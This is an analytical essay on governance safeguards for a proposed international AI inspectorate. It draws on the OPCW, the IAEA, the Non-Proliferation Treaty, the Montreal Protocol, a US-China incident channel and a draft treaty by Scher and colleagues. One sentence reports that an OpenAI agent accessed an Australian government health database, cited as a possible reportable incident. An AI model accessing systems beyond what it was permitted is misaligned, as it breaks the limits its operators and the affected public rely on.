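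Money probably explains many of the abstentions. The United States paid 22% of the budget and, according to an OPCW official who spoke to Brugger, had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. A government that thought the dismissal was wrong could still prefer it to the collapse of an organisation that was already cancelling inspections.

The pressure also affected Bustani's conduct. Mahley quoted a private document in which Bustani, seventeen days before the vote, offered to give the deputy's job to an American chosen by Washington if that would make the conference unnecessary. On the same day, he had told foreign ministers that he would give no special treatment to the largest contributors. The United States had every reason to publicise the offer, but if the quotation is accurate, the threat of dismissal had begun to compromise the director's independence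 before he was removed.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal found the dismissal unlawful. It held that an organisation's head can't be independent if the states that appoint him may dismiss him whenever they like. Removal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal awarded him his remaining salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages.

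He had not asked for his job back, and by then his successor was well into the term. The OPCW had to pay, so if the money came from its regular budget, the United States would have borne about 22% of the cost, a small sum for any government that wanted a director removed.

A fixed term therefore protects a director only if removing him is hard. An AI treaty could list the grounds for dismissal, have independent judges hear the case first, and then require the votes of two thirds of all member states. Bustani would have kept his post under that rule. But the rule might also protect a director who really was working for a great power, because his patron would need to persuade only just over a third of the members to stay away. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting the judges suspend a director on full pay for a few months while they examine serious evidence.

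These rules would not stop a large contributor from withholding its dues. A reserve large enough to cover a year without the largest contributor's payment would have given the OPCW's members a freer choice in 2002.

### Seven years at the OPCW

Since 1999, the OPCW's rules have also described it as a "non-career organisation" in which professional staff serve at most seven years. This turnover lets people from more countries hold posts and prevents any group of officials from entrenching itself.

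The OPCW's seven-year limit on staff service means that it loses experienced people. The OPCW (2003) set the target turnover at one seventh of the staff a year. At that rate, if everyone serves the full seven years, the average employee has been there for only three and a half. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit causes a brain drain and warn an AI body against repeating it. They give no figures, but the OPCW (2023) has acknowledged that the policy might keep the secretariat from doing its job as well as it should.

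The OPCW has repeatedly made exceptions to its seven-year limit on staff service. A 2003 decision let the director-general keep some staff beyond seven years, but not after 2009. Member states changed that deadline in 2006 and again in 2011, when the OPCW (2011) called the change a one-time measure that set no precedent. Separate decisions have since allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors, most recently *Rehiring of Inspectors* (OPCW, 2024). Few people have handled chemical weapons, and with all declared stockpiles now destroyed, new inspectors have little chance to learn on the job.

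In 2023 most governments supported modest changes to the OPCW's tenure limit. They agreed to let the director-general extend the service of up to 10 people by as much as three years. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) records that they did not agree on rehiring other former staff, because some delegations feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. The worry makes sense, since former staff come disproportionately from countries that were already well represented.

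The OPCW approved rehiring anyway sixteen months later. Up to 20 former employees at a time may return for another seven years, normally after at least three years away and only once (OPCW, 2025). The council will review the arrangement in 2027.

These exceptions recover some expertise, but they bring back the problem with renewable terms. An inspector in his sixth year knows that the director-general can grant a few people more time. He isn't guaranteed the full seven years either, because the 2003 decision confirms that the director-general may decline to renew a contract at any point within that period. A captured director-general could use both powers to reward cooperative inspectors and let difficult ones go.

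An AI body could give each inspector a single seven-year contract that it could end early only for proven misconduct or poor work. A committee on which the director has no vote could decide on extensions. The body might also replace staff at different rates depending on their skills. Knowledge of how to train a model goes out of date within a few years, so replacing technical testers often would do little harm. The ability to tell when a host is stalling, or when someone has tidied a site before a visit, stays useful much longer.

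### The revolving door

OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even an inspector earning $130,000 could nearly quadruple her salary by taking a $500,000 job at a company she used to inspect. Companies can influence inspectors without bribing them if inspectors notice which of their colleagues got good jobs afterwards.

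Short terms make this worse because they force everyone to look for another job. The table uses the earlier example of 60 inspectors in randomly drawn teams of eight, assuming everyone serves a full term.

| Length of service | Inspectors in their final year | Team has at least one | They are a majority of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2 | 25% | impossible |
| 7 years | about 9 | 75% | 0.1% |
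| 3 years | 20 | 97% | 7% |

Even a loyal inspector may spend her final year judging a company that she hopes will hire her. Under three-year terms, almost every team would include someone in that position. Career staff can also leave for industry, but they don't need a new job, so they can more easily risk antagonizing companies. Term limits meant to stop states from entrenching their people can therefore make it easier for industry to capture the body.

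The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former inspectors may not work for companies they inspected. With a seven-year limit, about nine inspectors would leave each year. Paying each of them $130,000 a year for two years would cost about $2.3 million annually, or 30% on top of the inspectors' salaries. Each inspector would still give up at least $370,000 a year in industry pay, and some good candidates would never apply.

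A cooling-off period for departing inspectors would also be awkward to enforce. California, home to several leading developers, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and its courts may be reluctant to enforce a similar promise to an international body. The treaty could instead make developers responsible for observing the waiting period. A developer that hired an inspector too early would then break the rules it must follow to operate, and the body wouldn't have to pursue a former employee across borders.

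People who join the body from industry often own shares in their old employer. If an inspector held $2 million of them, a finding that cut the price by 10% would cost him $200,000, more than a year's pay. The shares would also give him a reason to be hard on rival companies. Disqualifying him from cases about his old employer would not remove that incentive, so he should have to sell the shares. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, so the treaty could require developers to buy them back at a fair price.

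Once inspectors no longer hold shares in AI companies, the body can disqualify them only from cases involving their former employers. Suppose half of the 60 inspectors came from five companies, six from each. That rule would leave 54 inspectors for a case involving any one of the companies. Disqualifying them from cases involving any of the five would leave only 30, and would exclude everyone who had recently built the kind of system being inspected.

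University experts have conflicts too. Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses and away from studying its effects on society, and that some companies that employ panel members have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable findings. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's chips may be no more independent than one of its employees. Banning everyone with industry funding would leave few experts, so a body could instead cap such funding for those who decide on findings, for example at a tenth of their laboratory's budget.

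The UN panel relies mainly on disclosure. The UN General Assembly requires candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and to keep doing so once appointed. Its resolution doesn't require the declarations to be published or specify when a member must sell shares or sit out a discussion. The resolution leaves conflict-of-interest policy to the panel's own members, whereas governments decide the policy at the IPCC. The resolution also invites companies to help fund the panel, but requires those contributions to be public.

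Disclosing experts' interests without acting on them mostly helps outsiders who have time to examine the disclosures. An AI inspectorate could publish its experts' interests and have an ethics officer, whom the director could not dismiss, decide who must stand aside. Company engineers could still explain to inspectors how a system works, but they would leave the room before anyone discussed whether it broke the rules.

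## Whether the safeguards answer the distrust of frontier states

An inspectorate with honest staff and fair votes would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out of it. Both have reason to fear leaks, hostile majorities and biased inspectors, and good rules can reduce all three risks. But a government may also refuse to join because it accepts no outside authority over its companies, or because it is ahead in AI and wants to stay there.

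### What Washington and Beijing have said

The American position has hardly changed this year. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold the technology back. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition, and that rules made in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for tyrannical control.

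IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, offered partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative. At the Security Council on 23 September, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He was therefore willing to talk but not to give anyone else authority.

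Two of Kratsios's reasons are fears of capture. He worries that safety rules would protect established companies, which would mean industry had captured the rules, and that the wrong people could gain control of an international body and use it for tyranny. Founders could respond by exempting small developers and keeping the mandate narrow. But Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI, which leaves no room for a better design. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary on his speech to the Security Council a year earlier, understood him to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy and that the United States would lead in AI permanently.

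The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance in September. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The UN suits China well because it has a veto in the Security Council and found enough votes in the Human Rights Council to stop a debate on Xinjiang.

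China also gives up little by supporting global governance while the United States blocks it. That support does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and on chemical weapons China has argued that governments must exhaust all consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. China's position is more promising than the American one, but nobody has yet tested it with a specific demand for access.

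### Objections that better rules cannot meet

Even a body that worked perfectly would answer only one of the two kinds of objection. A government that feared only leaks would join a body that never leaked, but one that wanted to keep its lead would still refuse, because the leader would give up the most under even a perfectly fair limit on training. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

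| Objection | Most useful safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors will leak our secrets | A neutral data centre where nobody reads the code | Judging whether a model is dangerous still takes interviews and internal documents |
| A hostile majority will rule against us | Findings that need a majority in each of two groups of states | A few unaligned governments decide most cases, and others can press them |
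| The inspectors will be biased | Teams drawn by lot, with published dissents | Most of the experts come from the two rival countries |
| No outsider may have authority over us | None, though a body that only reports facts asks for less | A factual report can still lead other states to impose penalties |
| We would lose our lead | None | The limit itself is the objection |

The refusals in the last two rows can still change. For decades the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as legalised spying, but it accepted inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty. The United States had been demanding inspections almost anywhere, but it scaled its proposals back once Moscow seemed ready to agree, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants. Both governments had presented their positions as matters of principle, but the positions depended a good deal on who would inspect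 whom.

The American record on later treaties also suggests that safeguards seldom decide the matter. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information.

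All three texts offered some form of managed access, so managed access cannot explain why the United States accepted one and refused the others. To be ratified, an AI treaty would also need the support of two thirds of those voting in the Senate, so 34 senators could block it if all 100 voted.

### The incident channel

The two governments have agreed on something much smaller. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in mid-September that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A few days later he proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

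President Xi Jinping's state visit ended with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them. Both governments therefore now accept that some of the subjects an international body would deal with are proper to discuss with a rival.

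The United States and China have accepted very little beyond discussion. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear what counts as an incident. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Neither the United States nor China has said whether an event like that would require a warning to Beijing.

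As announced, the channel has no independent staff, budget or votes, so there is nothing to capture. Each government decides what to report, so either can hide an incident by not reporting it. An international body could add a modest check by storing a cryptographic commitment to each alert. If the two governments later disagreed about who had warned whom, either could prove what it had sent and when.

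### A council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, have written the most detailed design built around the frontier states. In their design, a technical body under an American and Chinese council would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

| Provision | Fear it addresses | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
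| The council decides by consensus | A hostile majority | The accused state blocks the finding |
| Each member can veto the technical body's decisions | A secretariat that exceeds its powers | Either state protects its own violators |
| American and Chinese inspectors must both approve monitored training runs in writing | Biased inspectors and secret progress by a rival | Either state stalls the other's laboratories |
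| Nobody may remove storage devices | Theft of weights or code | Inspectors remember what they read |
| The director-general serves four years, renewable once | A director who becomes entrenched | The director avoids offending either government before reappointment |
| Council members fund the body | Dependence on outside donors | Either state cuts off the money |

The written approvals, which apply to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would probably cause trouble most often. Such runs cost between about $14,000 and $1.4 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. Universities and small companies can afford many of them, so the inspectors would face a long queue, and an inspector could block a rival's project by never reviewing it.

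The treaty could limit this by making approval of a run automatic after 14 days unless an inspector objects in writing and gives a reason. The draft already proposes a list of permitted training methods, so automatic approval could be restricted to runs that use only those methods. An inspector who suspected that a run used other methods would still have time to object.

The ban on removing storage devices does little to protect ideas. Inspectors who check that a run uses only permitted methods have to learn how the developer trains its models, and half of them work for the rival. Information barriers would help, and the draft's limits on research would make stolen methods less useful while both sides obeyed them. But if the agreement collapsed, whoever had learned most from the inspections would start the new race with an advantage.

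Requiring consensus also makes it harder to lower the computing limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued for three years without the council agreeing to lower the limit, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft restricts research partly to prevent this, but some progress might continue in secret. A state good at finding better algorithms would then have a reason to veto any reduction in the limit.

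Deadlock over a violation could also last too long. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The two governments had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could act only if both agreed, and the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites. It admitted the violation only in 1989. The radar was still unfinished by then, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in six years.

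The draft reduces its dependence on the council by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. If a dispute is not settled, a government may take "protective actions". Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can extend to disrupting a dangerous project. This arrangement addresses the fear of a captured body more fully than any voting rule could, since neither power has to trust the body's reports. But it also means that a disagreement about evidence could become a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

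The two governments could also abuse the system together. They might agree to ignore each other's violations, or to approve their own companies' runs quickly while delaying everyone else's. The technical body could not stop them, because it answers to the council, but it could publish how many runs from each country the inspectors had approved, refused or left waiting, without revealing training secrets.

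Scher and colleagues would allow the council to grow, but if it kept deciding by consensus, each new member would add a veto. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would pass 81% of proposals and a council of five would pass 59%. The United States and China might therefore resist expansion even if they did not want to dominate anyone.

Neither government alone could easily capture a director-general whom both had to reappoint. If dismissal also required consensus, neither could push the director out, as the United States did to José Bustani at the OPCW. But either could refuse the director a second term, so a single longer term would suit this council even better than it would suit a large council.

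### Could good rules be enough?

The best argument for the safeguards is that a frontier state worries about its rival's secrets as well as its own. Inspections expose some of what its companies know, but they also help it learn whether its rival is breaking an agreement. A neutral data centre reduces this exposure without making violations harder to detect. A government that seriously feared a rival's secret project could therefore gain from inspections even if it disliked international bodies.

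Some of the companies with the most to lose from leaks also favour more checks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states check commitments. Neither request amounts to accepting an international inspectorate, and large companies may benefit from standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet. But their support makes it harder for a government to refuse all verification on the companies' behalf.

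Verification, however, is useful only to a government that wants the agreement being verified. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". Proof that China was obeying limits would be of little use to his administration, which does not want those limits for American companies. The methods that would best protect secrets may also take years to develop, so a government joining now would have to accept more exposure than it would under the eventual design.

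The second argument seems stronger for the present American government. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the incident channel is roughly such a measure. A serious accident, or evidence that the other side was about to take the lead, might change a government's mind about limits. Safeguards would then matter a lot, because a government that had decided to join would still need to persuade its legislators, companies and intelligence agencies.

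### Pressure from outside the rules

Even a frontier state that joined could put pressure on the body by withholding its dues, without breaking into its files or winning a vote. The threat of losing its vote does not always make a large contributor pay. After UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues because American law forbade the funding. It lost its vote two years later but still didn't pay, and it owed more than $600 million by the time it rejoined in 2023.

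A frontier state can also leave. The American withdrawal from UNESCO, announced in 2025, takes effect at the end of this month. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026 after giving a year's notice, without paying the roughly $260 million it owed in dues. The WHO had already cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth.

Also in January, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC withdrawal is particularly discouraging for anyone who hopes that the right safeguards will keep the country in an AI body. Governments already approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is about as much protection as a scientific body can offer a suspicious government, but the administration objected to the IPCC's subject, climate change.

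A state can put personal pressure on an international body's officials by sanctioning them. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, but by the end of 2025 it had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors over cases involving Americans or Israelis. American companies cannot legally do business with them, and foreign banks often refuse to as well. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the court, said that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

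Rules against dismissing a director or inspector do nothing about this, because an official can keep the job and still lose the use of a credit card. An AI inspectorate would be even more exposed than the court if it relied on American chips, cloud services and models. The court has decided to replace Microsoft's office software, but the inspectorate would find its chips harder to replace.

China could apply pressure in other ways. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the restrictions reduced supplies to other countries as well as the United States. The government of a country with a large electronics industry might therefore hesitate to vote for a finding against a Chinese company.

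The founders could make the body less vulnerable to financial pressure by funding it through assessed dues, which a treaty sets by formula, instead of voluntary gifts, to which donors can attach conditions. But a state can still withhold the dues it owes. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. An AI body with the same shares and an annual budget of $300 million would need a reserve of $66 million to cover a year without American dues, or $126 million if China stopped paying too. Adding 5% to every state's dues would take more than four years to build the smaller reserve.

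The body could instead cap each state's contribution at 10% of the total. Neither power could then remove more than a tenth of the body's income, but other members would have to pay about 38% more. Many of them might prefer to risk a larger loss of income if either power stopped paying.

Notice periods help mainly if inspections continue until the last day. With 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% efficiency, a state could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 29 days. A year's notice would give other governments time to respond before a law-abiding state could start such a run.

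A state may also try to shorten its notice period. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it revived the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. An AI treaty should therefore require a full new notice period after any suspension, though a government willing to break the treaty could ignore that rule too.

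Sanctions are harder to guard against. The treaty could forbid members from sanctioning staff for their official work, and the host country could guarantee them bank accounts. The body could also buy its own computers and run open-weight models on them. These measures would not bind a state that never joined, or stop foreign banks from obeying American law.

Members could deter withdrawal by agreeing that any state that leaves loses the benefits of membership. The United States would probably care little about losing a vote or a deposit. It would care more about losing access to inspections of Chinese data centres, provided those inspections had been finding things that American intelligence could not.

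## Whether the safeguards answer the distrust of other states

Other states have much less leverage than the United States or China, so they might never be able to change the body once they joined it. They worry less about leaks than about rules that bind them but exempt powerful states, or that deny them advanced AI in the name of safety.

### What these states fear

When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77, a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an account of the launch by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Iraq asked for meaningful steps to reduce disparities in AI infrastructure and technical skills. China warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Many governments also claimed a right to shape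 the UN's scientific panel. Oweke points out that governments may find scientists' work irrelevant if the scientists are completely isolated.

Both frontier states have given other countries some reason to fear exclusion this year. The United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, according to CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their model weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A health ministry that builds its services on either country's models could lose access to new versions because of a dispute it had no part in.

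Non-frontier states don't all have the same concerns, however. Wealthy allies such as Germany and Japan have their own experts, and worry about commercial disadvantage and about deals between Washington and Beijing. Large emerging powers such as Brazil and India may hope to build frontier models themselves, so a limit on training could stop them just as they were catching up. Many poor states have nobody who could tell whether an inspection report was any good.

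### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence of what happens when states accept unequal duties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promises them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

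During the negotiations, West Germany and other industrial states complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies while American competitors avoided them. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. The other four weapon states later made offers of their own.

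These offers are voluntary, and the weapon states decide which sites to include. The IAEA also has little reason to spend scarce money checking whether a country that already has nuclear weapons is diverting civilian uranium to make more, so it has inspected only a few of the hundreds of eligible American sites. In the 1980s, it spent more than half its inspection effort on Canada, Japan and West Germany, which had large civilian nuclear industries and no bombs, so the heaviest burden fell on wealthy allies rather than the poorest states.

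Access to technology caused a longer dispute. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on export restrictions, although most developing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no say in them. Iran has long argued that Article IV of the treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States has disputed this. Both governments can cite the article because it doesn't mention enrichment or any particular technology.

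In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual requirement that customers accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory, and had built a nuclear arsenal. States that had joined and given up the right to build nuclear weapons could reasonably ask why India now got much of the trade they had been promised for joining.

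The five nuclear-weapon states have partly kept their commitment to pursue disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. But all five still have nuclear weapons, and the other members gave up some of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely instead of for a fixed period.

Even so, nearly every country has joined the treaty, mainly because most governments gain more from their neighbours' restraint than they lose by accepting an unfair rule. The resentment has mattered more when the IAEA has needed new powers. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Brazil stated in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept further restrictions until the weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also refused the protocol, citing Israel's refusal to join the treaty.

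### Which parts would recur in AI

An AI treaty could permanently privilege some states without naming them. If it froze training at today's level but let developers keep using their existing models, the countries ahead when it took effect would remain ahead. A state without such models would be accepting much the same bargain as the non-nuclear states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless the AI treaty also gave it access to those models.

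Inspections might be less unequal than in the nuclear case. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, so inspectors would have to spend most of their time in powerful states. An exemption for military projects could reverse that. Monitoring clusters as small as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues could also reverse it, because it would cover university laboratories in countries with no frontier developer.

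Disputes over access would probably be worse for AI than for nuclear power. A country without nuclear power can generate electricity in other ways, but AI may affect most of its economy. Peaceful AI is also harder to separate from dangerous AI, because the model that helps design a vaccine might help design a pathogen. But sharing a model is much cheaper than building a reactor, so frontier states would have less excuse for failing to deliver what they promised.

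### The safeguards from the other side

Confidentiality protects developers, but it can leave council members voting on evidence they haven't seen. Six undecided members of the Security Council (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) faced a similar problem in early 2003, when the United States and Britain sought support for invading Iraq with claims based on intelligence the six could not check. A leaked memo showed that an American intelligence agency had asked its British counterpart to help eavesdrop on most of these delegations. Public reports from UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspection body, gave the six an independent source, and the two governments never put their resolution to a vote.

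An AI inspectorate could not publish that much. Letting members' own experts see the evidence in a neutral data centre would help Germany far more than a country with no suitable expert to send.

High voting thresholds can also protect the strong much better than the weak. Suppose one of the 11 unaligned states in the earlier council of 24 breaks the rules and votes against the finding. If neither bloc has a stake in the case, all 23 other members can judge the evidence independently, with the same 80% accuracy as before. The table compares the chance of a finding against this state with the earlier figures for a guilty member of bloc A or B.

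| Rule | Guilty member of A | Guilty member of B | Guilty unaligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Two thirds | 32% | 62% | 93% |
| Three quarters | never | 9% | 69% |

Under a simple majority, the three are almost equally likely to face a finding for the same conduct. Under a two-thirds rule, the unaligned state is nearly three times as likely to face one as a member of A that did the same thing. Small states sometimes favour supermajorities as protection against the great powers, but on findings of fact a supermajority would mostly protect other states.

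Rotation gives small states a turn on the council, but they may have to leave just as they learn the job. On the IAEA's Board, 13 of the 35 seats go to members that the outgoing Board designates as the most advanced in nuclear technology, in the world or in their region, and the strongest of these return every year. The other 22 members serve two-year terms and normally can't run again immediately. Delegates from advanced states can therefore draw on their governments' long experience on the Board, which many other delegates can't do.

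A seat can also make a government more attractive to a patron. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that a country's American aid rose by 59% on average when it joined the Security Council as a rotating member, and that the increase was larger in years with important votes. A patron can also punish a government for its vote, as the United States did when it cut off most of its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990. A nationality quota guarantees a poor region a vote, but it can't ensure that the government casting it votes freely.

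Secret ballots on findings would help, because a patron would find it harder to check whether it got the votes it paid for. But they would also prevent citizens from checking how their own government voted. That seems acceptable when the question is whether a developer exceeded a limit, but much less so when the council is choosing a penalty.

### Knowledge, equal duties and benefits

Double majorities could give non-frontier states a collective veto. The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, for example, has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If they can't agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. This rule suits decisions about money, but applying it to findings of violations would let either group protect its own violators.

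The rules for reserved seats need to define carefully who qualifies. Singapore and Chad both belong to the G77, so a seat for developing countries could go to a state richer than most of Europe. The founders could instead reserve seats for countries below a certain level of income or computing power, alongside a regional quota.

Training officials is the most popular remedy, but its effects are easy to overstate. China has promised about 5,000 training places for developing countries, or about 37 for each G77 member if divided equally. A few dozen trained people could transform a small ministry. But a short course won't teach someone to examine a frontier model, and companies may hire away those who do learn.

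Permanent teams of analysts would be more useful for checking findings. Argentina and Brazil set up something similar in 1991, a joint nuclear inspectorate. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both countries. An AI body could support five regional teams of 12 analysts, who would examine evidence for every state in their region. At $250,000 per analyst, including overheads, this would cost $15 million a year, or 5% of the earlier example budget of $300 million. The money should come from assessed dues, and the region's governments should choose the analysts. Otherwise the director could deny money or staff to a team that kept finding mistakes.

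Frontier states should also have the same inspection duties as everyone else, rather than volunteering for inspection. The body could distribute its random visits in proportion to declared computing power, so that a country with half the world's AI chips would receive about half the visits. It could publish those shares without revealing secrets. Military data centres would be the hardest part, because frontier states would probably demand an exemption for them, but network recorders and information barriers might let those states show compliance without admitting inspectors to the projects.

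Benefits are worth much more if the treaty guarantees them. The IAEA helps poorer members use nuclear technology in areas such as cancer treatment and farming, but it pays for this programme mainly with voluntary contributions. It can draw on members' assessed dues to pay for inspections. Donors can therefore cut the benefits while the obligations continue.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a better model. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help them pay for compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for financial help. If promised help doesn't arrive, a developing country can report that it is unable to comply, and the other members must then meet to consider the problem before they can begin non-compliance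 procedures against it.

If an AI treaty copied that last rule, a state would be allowed to carry out a dangerous training run because its grant was late. Frontier states could instead pay several years of contributions into a fund in advance. The body could distribute the money by a published formula, because a director who could choose the recipients could easily buy votes.

Access to models involves a harder choice. A state that downloads the weights can keep using the model, but nobody can withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the state uses the model over the internet, the developer can cut off dangerous uses, but the developer's government can also cut off the whole country. One compromise would be to run approved models in several regional data centres under the body's control. Operators could cut off an individual user, but cutting off a state would require a council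 vote. This wouldn't give an emerging power the independent industry it might want, and developers would have to let their weights leave their home country.

### Whether a fair body would be too weak

One objection is that a treaty with enough concessions to satisfy every state would not constrain any of them. The United States might reject guaranteed access to its models, Brazil might reject a permanent training limit, and negotiators might settle for seminars and an annual report. CSIS describes the resolution behind the UN's panel and Dialogue as a lowest-common-denominator compromise, and it doesn't restrict anyone's AI.

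The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty with broad membership can have strong rules. Every UN member has ratified it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it controls. But companies soon had substitutes to sell, and the richest countries wanted the restrictions. A more capable AI model has no comparable substitute, and the US government doesn't currently want limits.

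The nuclear treaty suggests that a body can be unequal and still reasonably effective. Perhaps a few powerful states could agree on strict rules first and add benefits later. But a developer facing limits at home might move its training elsewhere. Any country with enough electricity, chips and money could host it, and a government that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to refuse. Sanctions might deter some hosts, but they would confirm the suspicion that the rules serve powerful states.

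For a body that restricts training, I think equal inspection duties and advance funding matter more than universal agreement on every detail. Governments need to agree to join, but they don't need a veto over each later decision.

 

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile created an organisation aimed largely at these states. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. WAICO is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

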